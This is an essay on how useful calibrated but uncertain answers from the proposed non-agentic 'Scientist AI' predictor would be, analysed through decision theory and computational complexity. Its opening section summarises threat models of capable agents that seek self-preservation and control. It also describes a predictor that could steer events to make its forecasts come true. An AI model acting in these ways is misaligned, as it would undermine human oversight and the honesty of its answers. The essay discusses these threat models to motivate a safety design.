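# What calibrated uncertainty costs in usefulness when AI answers hard scientific questions

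## Why a safety-minded predictor gives uncertain answers

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence that models the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out the design with colleagues in 2025 and founded a non-profit in Montreal, LawZero, to build it. The core of the system estimates the probability that a user's statement is true. Its designers expect this restricted role to make it safer than the systems that AI companies now sell, but it may also make it less useful. On a hard scientific question, an honest estimate can fall well short of certainty. A chemist who asks whether a molecule binds to a protein may get back a probability of 0.4.

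The case for the restriction starts with the agents that leading companies are building. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. The paper argues that a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gain control over its surroundings, because both would help it achieve that goal, and that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule this out. It proposes building AI that understands the world but has no goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares this ideal to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about where it lands.

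### From a statement to a probability

The Predictor is the trained component at the centre of the design. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it takes the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" as input and outputs 0.05, the estimated probability that the statement is true. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but they are for which words come next in a text.

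That difference depends on the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a record of what a particular source said at a particular time. The Predictor therefore learns something about the people who wrote a web page calling the Earth flat, but it still has to weigh their claim against the rest of the evidence.

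The number that the Predictor aims at has an exact definition. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start from a prior $P_0$, a spread of initial belief over possible causal models of the world, and a fixed dataset $D_n$. The posterior probability of a statement $y$ in a context $x$ is then

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

which is what the prior and the data imply for the statement if someone could carry out all the reasoning. Nobody can, so a neural network, written $Q$, approximates it. Training minimises a penalty that reaches zero only when $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every question.

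The penalty has no term for what happens after someone reads an answer. LawZero explains why with an example from football. A Brazilian player who also forecasts Brazil's World Cup results could make his forecast accurate by predicting defeat and then throwing the game. A predictor rewarded for later outcomes during training could similarly influence events to match its predictions, but training against a fixed dataset offers no reward for doing so.

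The Predictor is called by a scaffold, ordinary program code that also controls how its answers are used. The scaffold can withhold an answer when the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high. It can also call a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the lines of a proof sketch. The Predictor evaluates these statements to improve its estimate.

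### Calibrated, hedged and vague

A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. If it gives a probability of 0.05 to each of a thousand different statements, about fifty of them should turn out true. If two hundred do, 0.05 was too low. A single outcome shows very little, so if the predictor gives 0.05 to rain in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030 and it rains, that would not prove the 0.05 wrong.

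A predictor can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose that one compound in twenty in a chemical library binds to a target. A predictor that answers 0.05 for every compound is perfectly calibrated but gives the chemist no help in choosing which to test. It lacks resolution, meaning that its probabilities do not separate the true cases from the false ones. The design also does not guarantee calibration. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they concede that the posterior can be mistaken when the prior is bad or the data are thin. A Predictor that matched such a posterior exactly would still be wrong about the world more often than its probabilities indicated.

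A hedged answer, meaning a probability well away from 0 and 1, is different from a vague one. One reader may take "The compound may well show activity" to mean 0.3 and another 0.8, and no later result can count against it. If the answer is 0.55 instead, researchers can score it along with many others, and a chemist can rank the compound above one given 0.4.

Bengio sometimes reduces the Predictor's probability to three categories. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a probability close to 1 counts as true, one close to 0 counts as false, and anything between counts as unknown. This suits his argument there that a confident answer deserves trust, a property the 2026 paper calls epistemic caution, but it discards the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. Much of the complaint that uncertain answers are useless applies more to the label "unknown" than to the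 probability itself.

### Chance, missing data and unfinished reasoning

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Even with every possible measurement, no one could know in advance whether a particular radioactive atom will decay within the hour, and for practical purposes the same is true of the weather on a given day years ahead. An uncertain answer is the best anyone can give to such questions, and a larger computer would not improve it.

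Other uncertainty comes from missing data. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories, A and B, that fit all past observations equally well. The Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to seek the experiment that would decide between them. If theory A gives a drug a 0.9 chance of working, theory B gives it 0.2, and the two theories are equally credible, the posterior probability that it works is 0.55. Further reasoning can't change that figure because the existing data don't favour either theory, so someone has to run the experiment.

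A predictor can also be uncertain because it has not carried out the reasoning that would settle a question. For example, a predictor that has not computed the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi should give a probability of about 0.5 that the digit is even, and over many such questions this answer would be well calibrated. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so the posterior is 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues call such statements deducible, and note that even establishing that a statement is deducible can take a great deal of computation.

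More computation reduces only the uncertainty that comes from unfinished reasoning. According to the 2025 paper, more computing power brings the Predictor's answer closer to the posterior, while more or better data reduces the uncertainty in the posterior itself. Extra computation therefore need not make an answer more definite. For example, a predictor that had considered only theory A would give a probability of 0.9 for the drug, and more computation would lower it to 0.55.

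Most scientific questions combine three sources of doubt: calculations nobody has done, facts nobody has measured, and chance. Physics largely determines whether a molecule binds to a protein, so part of the doubt about a drug comes from undone calculations. Whether the molecule then helps patients also depends on unmeasured biology and on some luck in who enrols in the trial. Some doubts are also harder to remove than others. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a machine can check a candidate solution in mathematics or program search at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

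A bare 0.55 does not show whether the uncertainty comes from computational error or from chance or missing data, which is a gap in the current design. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial repair. The claim "the posterior lies between 0.45 and 0.65" is either true or false given the data, so a Predictor can give an uncertain answer about the drug and a confident one about the interval. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.1, an answer of 0.55 places the posterior inside that interval, and the remaining uncertainty there comes from chance or missing data. But this requires knowing the size of the error, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring this computational uncertainty to future work. Until then, a laboratory given a 0.55 cannot tell from the number whether to buy more computing or order an assay.

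### Thinking longer, searching and acting

If an answer is uncertain because the reasoning is unfinished, the remedy is more computation, which doesn't require turning the system into an agent, though arguments often treat the two as the same. Computing a distant digit of pi is only a long calculation. A chess program also searches, playing out thousands of possible lines and keeping the best one. Its search aims at winning the game but affects nothing outside its own model of the board. Search can also be hidden. The 2025 paper gives the example of a chess-playing neural network that proposes a move instantly, using a form of planning that training has built into its weights. An agent in a laboratory goes further. It picks an experiment, orders the reagents, reads the result and picks the next experiment, so its choices change the world as well as its estimates.

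Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three properties that vary by degree: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. By their account, a longer calculation adds only intelligence. The chess program has a goal but almost no affordances, while the laboratory agent has all three properties.

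In his talk, Bengio instead measures agency by how reliably a system reaches its goal despite randomness and opponents. His example is the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a game needs about a hundred of them, random play finds a winning line with probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$, so picking one out takes about 660 bits of information. By this measure a strong Go program is highly agentic, even though it can only place stones. The two accounts therefore disagree about search, which matters here because finding a proof or a route to synthesise a molecule looks much more like Go than like computing digits of pi.

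The design places no limit on how long the system may calculate. According to the 2026 paper, the scaffold may consult databases, run simulations and execute code, provided that this reduces the error on the current question and that the results reach the Predictor only as evidence. The paper rules out training the Predictor on the effects of its own answers. The safety argument therefore allows deeper thought but does not allow the Predictor, at least, to learn by trial and error in the world.

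### The worry at full strength

The questions worth paying for are hard, and a Predictor with a realistic amount of computing power will often answer them with a probability near 0.5. A drug company that gets this answer must still run the assay it would have run anyway, and a mathematician still has no proof. In safety-critical uses, the designers prefer the system to abstain when uncertainty is large, so some users would get no number at all.

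Rivals, meanwhile, deliver finished results. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day in the autumn of 2026, and that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules under development. Because customers and investors favor companies that produce results, the builders of the safer design must either accept a small niche or give their system more search, then experiments to run, then feedback from those experiments, until the safety argument no longer applies to it.

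Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more agentic and autonomous. An appendix to the 2026 paper addresses the objection that a non-agentic system would lose because competitive systems must run experiments and adapt as they go. The reply is that audited scaffold code or people can act while the Predictor stays disinterested. This explains how the system could gather information, but leaves open whether the Predictor's estimates would be sharp enough to compete. The paper treats the design of a full agent around the Predictor as outside its scope.

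The comparison with rivals is also weaker than it looks. A solution to an open problem in mathematics is definite because others can check the proof, but a list of solved problems doesn't show how often attempts failed. Each of the seventeen molecules under development has some probability of failing in the clinic, even if no one states it.

Nobody can yet settle the matter by testing a Scientist AI. The 2025 paper makes its argument without equations. The 2026 paper adds formal definitions and a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous Predictor, but its claims about accuracy hold only given enough data and computation. It also lists requirements for labelling the training data without giving a finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical validation for later. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating each component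 at increasing scales. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a friendly account from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems.

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor by December 2026. Estimates of how often such a system would answer 0.5, and how much that would reduce its usefulness to users, therefore have to rely on theory and on the record of other predictors, including language models, drug-binding software and human forecasters.

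## Decision theory on the value of an uncertain answer

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It measures the value of a probability by comparing how well people do when they act on it with how well they would do without it. That value depends on what they stand to gain or lose as well as on the predictor, so the same answer can be valuable to one user and worthless to another.

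The following drug-screening example uses hypothetical figures, and its calculations do not come from a published study. A laboratory has 1,000 compounds, of which 10 bind to a target protein, but nobody knows which ones. Testing a compound costs $1,000 and shows conclusively whether it binds, and each binder found is worth $50,000. Testing every compound would cost $1 million and find binders worth $500,000, so without further information the laboratory should test nothing.

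### The threshold for acting

Meteorologists have worked on this kind of choice since the early twentieth century under the name of the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who can pay a cost $C$ for protection against bad weather that would otherwise cause a loss $L$. If the probability of bad weather is $p$, going unprotected costs $pL$ on average. The user should therefore pay for protection when $pL$ exceeds $C$, which means when

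$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

In the drug screen, the benefit of finding a binder replaces the avoided loss. The decision threshold is the $1,000 cost of a test divided by the $50,000 benefit of a binder, so the laboratory should test any compound with more than a 2% probability of binding.

A flat predictor gives every compound the base rate, 1%. It is calibrated, but 1% is below the threshold, so the laboratory tests nothing and earns nothing. A coarse predictor gives 10% for 50 of the compounds and 0.53% for the other 950. It is also calibrated, since five compounds in each group bind. The laboratory tests the 50 for $50,000, finds five binders together worth $250,000, and earns $200,000.

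With perfect knowledge, the laboratory would test only the ten binders and earn $490,000. With the coarse predictor, which never gives a probability above 10%, it would still earn about 41% of that. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) measures weather forecasts on the same scale, where 0 is the best a user can do from the base rate alone and 1 is the best they could do with a perfect forecast.

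If the coarse predictor had to give the more likely answer, yes or no, it would answer no a thousand times and the laboratory would earn nothing. Palmer and Richardson found a milder version of this loss at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre runs one detailed forecast, which gives a yes or no answer on heavy rain, and an ensemble of runs whose spread gives a probability. For summer rain over Europe in 2014, the probabilities were worth more at every ratio of cost to loss. The single forecast had no value for users with very high or very low ratios. Forecasters can easily close some of that gap by using the single forecast's past errors to attach a probability to it, but the ensemble still did better several days ahead.

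A laboratory with a tight budget may run out of money before it reaches its threshold, in which case only the order of the probabilities affects which compounds it should test. If it can afford only 20 tests, it should pick 20 of the 50 compounds at 10%, and it can expect two binders and a profit of $80,000.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The standard way to score probabilities on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the probability $p_t$ and the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false:

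$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - p_t)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor scores 0. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into parts. Sort the questions into groups that received the same answer, so that $n_k$ questions received the probability $P_k$ and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them turned out true. Write $\bar{o}$ for the share of true statements overall. Then

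$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. Resolution measures how well the predictor tells cases apart. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets it as the amount by which the predictor's score, after its calibration is corrected, beats the score from always giving the base rate.

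Both predictors in the drug screen have a reliability term of zero, and the uncertainty term is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The flat predictor has no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.0099. The coarse predictor has a resolution of about 0.0004, which lowers its score only to 0.0095. A perfect predictor would have a resolution of 0.0099, so the coarse predictor has about 4% of the maximum. Someone who looked only at Brier scores could easily conclude that the two predictors are equally useful, although the coarse predictor earns $200,000 and the flat one earns nothing.

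A check of calibration alone would miss the difference. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated weather whose expected value changed at random from one occasion to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the expected value each time, while a second forecaster ignored it and always issued the same long-run distribution. Over 10,000 occasions, both passed the usual calibration test, which checks where the outcomes fall within the forecast distributions.

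Gneiting and his colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, a sharp predictor gives probabilities near 0 or 1. If it is also calibrated, the variance of its answers around the base rate equals its resolution. Calibration has to come first because a predictor that only answers 0 or 1 is as sharp as possible but may still be wrong half the time.

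Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't improve resolution. Suppose an overconfident predictor gave 90% for the coarse predictor's 50 compounds, when the correct figure was 10%. At $1,000 a test, the laboratory would make the same choices with either figure. At $25,000 a test, the threshold would be 50%, so the laboratory would test all 50 and spend $1.25 million to find binders worth $250,000. Once it had a record of results, it could correct this by relabelling 90% as 10%. Relabelling couldn't help the flat predictor, because all of its answers are the same.

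### Why 4% of the resolution can bring 41% of the value

The two percentages differ because they cover different ranges of users. For a calibrated predictor, resolution divided by its maximum is the Brier skill score. Richardson shows that this score equals the overall value to an imaginary population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Most of these users have thresholds above 10% and would never act on the coarse predictor, so it changes nothing for them. The laboratory's threshold of 2% lies in the narrow band where the predictor helps.

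Richardson reports a similar case from real forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 20 mm of rain in a day. Such rain fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users they suited best got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

Low thresholds seem common in practice, although the evidence is thin. In the studies Richardson lists, the ratio of cost to loss is 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He warns that little is known about most users' costs and recommends reporting several measures of skill. The same caution applies to a scientific predictor, because a particular laboratory can't work out what the predictor is worth to it from one average benchmark score.

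Definite answers can be worth less than hedged ones. A selective predictor might give 100% for two of the binders and 0.80% for each of the other 998 compounds. It would be calibrated and have about 20% of the maximum resolution, but the laboratory would test only those two compounds and earn $98,000, less than half of what it earns with the coarse predictor. The selective predictor becomes more valuable once a test costs more than $3,125. At $10,000 a test, the laboratory earns $80,000 with it and nothing with the coarse one.

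QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one source of information as at least as informative as another if every decision maker can do at least as well with it, whatever they stand to gain or lose. The statistician David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone with the first source could imitate the second by discarding information or adding noise. A laboratory with the coarse predictor can imitate the flat one by ignoring which group a compound is in, so the coarse predictor is at least as good for every user.

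Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, found that when there are only two possible states, such as "binds" and "doesn't bind", experiments can be compared by their two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. In practice, this means checking every threshold. Neither the coarse predictor nor the selective one does at least as well as the other at every threshold, so which is better depends on what a test costs. Many arguments about whether hedged answers are useful leave out this cost.

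### What certainty is worth

So far the laboratory has taken its probabilities as given, but it could also pay for more computation. To decide whether to do so, it needs to know how much a better answer would be worth. The engineer Ronald Howard developed the theory of this "value of information" in the 1960s. The value of perfect information is the most that a decision maker should pay to learn the outcome before choosing. UBC Wiki compares it to what a gambler would pay a fortune teller for the result of a match.

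For one compound the calculation takes two steps. Suppose first that its probability *p* is above the threshold, so the laboratory would test it anyway. Certainty would change that choice only if the compound doesn't bind, which has probability 1 − *p*, and would then save the cost of the test. Suppose instead that *p* is below the threshold, so the laboratory would skip the compound. Certainty would help only if the compound does bind, and would then bring in the benefit minus the cost of the test. So

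$$\text{value of certainty} = \begin{cases}(1-p)\times \text{cost} & \text{above the threshold,}\\[2pt] p\times(\text{benefit}-\text{cost}) & \text{below it.}\end{cases}$$

The two lines meet at the threshold, where the value is highest. In the drug screen the peak is $980.

| Probability of binding | Best choice | Expected profit from testing | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | Skip | −$737 | $258 |
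| 1% | Skip | −$500 | $490 |
| 2% | Either | $0 | $980 |
| 10% | Test | $4,000 | $900 |
| 50% | Test | $24,000 | $500 |
| 90% | Test | $44,000 | $100 |

Certainty about a single compound is always worth less than $1,000, because the $1,000 test already reveals the truth. Where a cheap test exists, its price limits what anyone should pay for further thought about one candidate. The laboratory has no such limit when the only way to find out is to commit to the whole project.

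These values are upper limits, because a real calculation rarely gives a certain answer. A calculation that doesn't change the decision is worth nothing, however much it changes the probability. Suppose a compound is at 10%, and a longer calculation would return either 5% or 15% with equal chances. The laboratory would test the compound in both cases, so it shouldn't pay for the calculation. If the calculation would instead return either 1% or 19% with equal chances, the laboratory would skip the compound half the time, and the calculation would be worth $250.

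Computation can also be worth its price without producing a confident answer. Suppose that a longer run on the 950 unpromising compounds gave 95 of them a 4% probability and the rest 0.14%. The laboratory would test the 95 and earn another $95,000 on average, so the run would be worth buying at any price below $100 per compound, even though it gave no compound a probability above 4%.

Across the whole screen, a perfect predictor would earn $290,000 more than the coarse one, $45,000 from avoiding the 45 failed tests and $245,000 from finding the five binders among the untested compounds. A rival with a perfect predictor could therefore charge up to $290,000 more than the coarse predictor's maker for the same job. Hedged answers can thus be profitable to use while developers still have a strong reason to buy more computation. But this calculation covers only the value of better answers, and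 is no reason to prefer an agent over a longer computation as the way to get them.

### Many cheap choices and one expensive one

The laboratory can rely on averages because it makes many small bets. If each of 50 compounds has an independent 10% chance of binding, the laboratory loses money only when none of them binds, which has about a 0.5% chance of happening. But if all 50 estimates rest on the same wrong model of the protein, they are not independent. They can fail together, and running more tests does not reduce that risk.

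Averages help less when a company has one large decision to make. The drug in the earlier example had a 0.55 probability of working, because two equally credible theories gave it 0.9 and 0.2. If a trial costs $50 million and a working drug is worth $100 million, the threshold is 50%, so the company should run the trial, with an expected profit of $5 million. But it has a 45% chance of losing $50 million, and it can't repeat the bet enough times for the results to average out.

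Certainty is worth far more to this company than to the laboratory. By the formula above, it is worth 0.45 × $50 million, or $22.5 million, which is four and a half times the expected profit. In general, the peak value of certainty is the benefit multiplied by *t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. This peak is about 2% of the benefit in the drug screen, and it is highest, at 25%, when acting costs half as much as success would bring, as it does for the company.

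More computation would be worth nothing to this company, because its doubt comes from missing data. An experiment that settled which theory was right would be worth $15 million, because the company would then run the trial only if the favourable theory was correct. The company can't tell from the 0.55 alone whether to buy more computation or the experiment, and at these stakes the wrong purchase would be expensive.

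Attitudes to risk also change the threshold. Richardson accounts for them by replacing money with utility, a scale on which the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. An outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that would be just as attractive as having that outcome for certain. If the failed trial would bankrupt the company, it might prefer to do nothing unless success were at least 80% likely. With that threshold, it would hold off if the answer were 55%.

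The basic model leaves out time. Richardson's results apply to choices between two actions with fixed consequences, so they don't cover a company that can run the $15 million experiment before deciding. If the trial is irreversible, waiting for the experiment can be worth more than acting on today's probability, and a hedged answer is useful mainly as a reason to delay.

*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the cost-loss model to repeated choices in which losses build on one another and users lose trust after repeated false alarms. In that study, the value of a forecast depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding. Lost trust could also hurt the laboratory in the drug screen, where 45 of the 50 tests fail even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated. There is about a 7% chance that the first 20 tests all fail, and a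 manager who stopped there would lose $20,000 and miss all five binders.

### Is an answer near 50% useless?

An answer of 50% would be excellent news for the laboratory. It is 25 times the threshold, and testing a compound with that probability brings an expected profit of $24,000. A certain answer would raise that profit by only $500, so the uncertain answer gives the laboratory 98% of the expected profit that a certain one would. It is also highly informative, because it raises the estimate from a base rate of 1%.

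The complaint is right about a predictor that gives 50% to every statement in a set where half are true, because it has no resolution. A user who sees a single 50% has to know the base rate to tell whether the predictor has contributed anything.

An answer near 50% also helps little when the threshold for acting is near 50%. The company with the $50 million trial can expect to gain $5 million by acting on its 55% estimate, compared with $27.5 million if it could know the result in advance. The estimate therefore provides about 18% of the value of certainty, and a small error in it could reverse the decision.

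The result is worse for someone who needs near-certainty before acting. A research group might want to build several years of work on an unproven claim, when it would lose 19 times as much if the claim is false as it would gain if the claim is true. The group should then proceed only if the claim is more than 95% likely to be true. If a predictor puts the probability at 50%, the group should leave the claim alone, as it would have done without the predictor. An improvement to 80% or 90% would not change that decision, so the group would still gain nothing.

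## Complexity theory on why some answers stay uncertain

A predictor can have all the information that determines an answer and still lack the time to compute it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, helps explain when this happens. It covers only uncertainty that comes from unfinished reasoning, not uncertainty from missing data or chance.

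### Short rules and long calculations

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses Go as an example. The game has nine rules, which fit on one page of code. Those rules determine the best move in every position, but finding it for certain would take far more computation than anyone has. Similarly, the basic equations of physics are short, and a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. But calculating a molecule's properties exactly from those equations is infeasible, so scientists approximate the properties with computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks.

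Some of the computation goes to causes that the question doesn't mention. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but to say how likely rain is if the grass is wet, a predictor also has to consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of them. If 100 relevant yes-or-no facts are unknown, it has to add up the probabilities of $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$.

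Limited computing power can also change which theory a predictor relies on. For large molecules, Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to give more weight to the approximate theories of chemistry than to quantum physics, because it could actually calculate what chemistry predicts.

### The hardness of inference

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in belief networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that any method for solving an NP-hard problem must, on some inputs, take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

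If each of the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula is set by tossing a fair coin, the probability that the formula comes out true is the number of its solutions divided by $2^{100}$. Computing that probability exactly would therefore give the number of solutions. Even learning whether it is above zero would reveal whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting solutions, and that even approximating the count to within a very large factor is NP-hard.

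If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, it is easy to approximate the answer by tossing the coins about ten thousand times and recording how often the formula holds. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard when the probability is conditional on evidence.

To see why, imagine an alarm with two possible triggers, A and B, and a coin toss that decides which one to install. Trigger A sounds the alarm if 100 coins satisfy the formula. Trigger B sounds it if 200 coins all land heads. Suppose the alarm sounds. If the formula has even one solution, A is at least $2^{100}$ times more likely than B to have been installed, so its probability is almost 1. If the formula has no solution, the probability of A is 0. A method that always estimated this probability with an error clearly below 0.5 could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, which is the NP-hard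 problem.

A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 0.5. Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee a smaller error on every belief network, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, contrary to common belief.

### What a single pass can compute

A network that answers in a single pass faces a tighter limit, because its number of sequential steps does not grow with the length of the question. Almost all large language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer processes all the words in parallel. A transformer with 100 layers therefore has roughly 100 stages in which to build one result on another, even if the problem requires two million steps of reasoning.

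*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys attempts to make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. Most results for single-pass transformers place them within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using simple logic gates and majority-vote gates. Such circuits can perform many steps in parallel but only a few in sequence.

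Tracking a ball under five shuffled cups seems to lie outside this class. Given the ball's starting position and a list of swaps, a person can easily track it one swap at a time. Under a widely held conjecture, no TC⁰ circuits can do this for lists of every length, so any single-pass transformer would fail on some sufficiently long lists. If the starting position and swaps were random, a predictor that had lost track could still be calibrated by giving each cup a probability of 0.2, even though the starting position and swaps determine exactly where the ball is.

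These limits depend on idealised assumptions. In the usual model, the number of layers is constant, the numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and the input can be arbitrarily long. Real models accept only a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that small modelling choices, such as how the network distributes its attention over the input, can significantly change the results. Researchers have also only conjectured, not proved, that many of the larger classes contain problems outside TC⁰.

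### What written steps add

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, a technique called chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that the gain depends on how many steps the transformer writes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites the paper's result that a transformer writing a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

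| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory, a class fairly close to TC⁰ |
| About *n* | At least everything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the benefit of extra steps never runs out. Write CoT(*r*) for the problems that transformers can solve in about *r*(*n*) written steps. For any reasonable budget of at least *n* steps, and any ε above zero,

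$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

Raising the budget from $n^2$ to $n^{2.1}$, for example, makes at least one new problem solvable. The proof starts from known ways of simulating transformers on ordinary computers and ordinary computers on transformers. On their own, these simulations only separate a budget of *t* steps from one of $t^9$. Le and colleagues narrow the gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, so that the same number of steps is a smaller budget relative to the input's length. This technique doesn't work for budgets smaller than the input's length, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that reads a long document and writes a few lines of reasoning.

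The theorems describe what the network could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find a setting that uses the extra steps well, so experiments are needed to measure how much those steps help in practice. The upper limits are firmer because they hold for every setting of the weights, however much computing went into training.

In the Scientist AI, the limit on a single pass applies to the Predictor's direct answers but not to the whole system. Bengio and colleagues compare these answers to fast, intuitive thinking and the Explainer's chains of statements to slow deliberation. The theorems about chain of thought apply here only by analogy, because the Explainer samples several sets of statements and averages the Predictor's answers over them. The theorems still support the view that a non-agentic system can become more capable by computing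 for longer.

Some problems stay impractical even with longer chains of reasoning. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that the time needed to play Go perfectly under Japanese rules grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no polynomial number of written steps is enough.

### Typical questions and worst cases

Robson's theorem describes how the difficulty of Go grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't settle how hard the game is on the standard 19-by-19 board. The other hardness results show that any fast method fails on some inputs, but those may be inputs no scientist would ever ask about. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve logical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, even though the general problem is NP-hard, because their formulas have a structure that programs can exploit.

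An exact answer is also often unnecessary. Go programs beat the best human players without finding perfect moves. A laboratory that tests any compound with more than a 2% chance of binding only needs to know whether a compound's chance is above 2%.

But typical questions aren't always easy either. Much of modern encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes chosen at random. Such products appear to be hard to factor even in the typical case, and a predictor asked about a digit of one of the factors might do little better than the base rate.

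The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find the outcome much faster than by running every step. But he says any such process also has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that a short calculation can predict, and that scientists have mostly concentrated on those.

Wolfram trained a neural network to predict how a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule, would continue. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and it was trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Its predictions were mostly right where the behaviour was simple. Where the behaviour was complicated, they were often only roughly right, and small errors grew as the prediction went on. Wolfram concludes that AI will never solve all of science, but his conclusion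 rests on a general principle he proposes himself, and the experiment used one small network. The experiment still illustrates how a predictor can do well on some questions about a system and poorly on others, even when the same simple rule determines all the answers.

A chemist can't use complexity theory to determine whether a particular protein is an easy case. That depends on how much exploitable structure the problem has, which researchers have to find out by testing predictors on real compounds.

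### Sensible doubt about mathematical facts

Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that probabilities that respect every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic must give 1 to the actual output of any computation that finishes. By that standard, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi is mistaken to give a probability of 0.1 to the statement that it is a 7, even though 0.1 is the obvious answer.

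Researchers have therefore looked for standards that suit a reasoner with limited time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) requires the probabilities to come from an algorithm with a bounded running time, and proposes a minimum test for that algorithm. The test uses Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers about 30% begin with a 1. If a number is too large to compute, a good method should assign a probability of about 0.30 to its first digit being 1. Treating all nine possible first digits as equally likely would give only 0.11.

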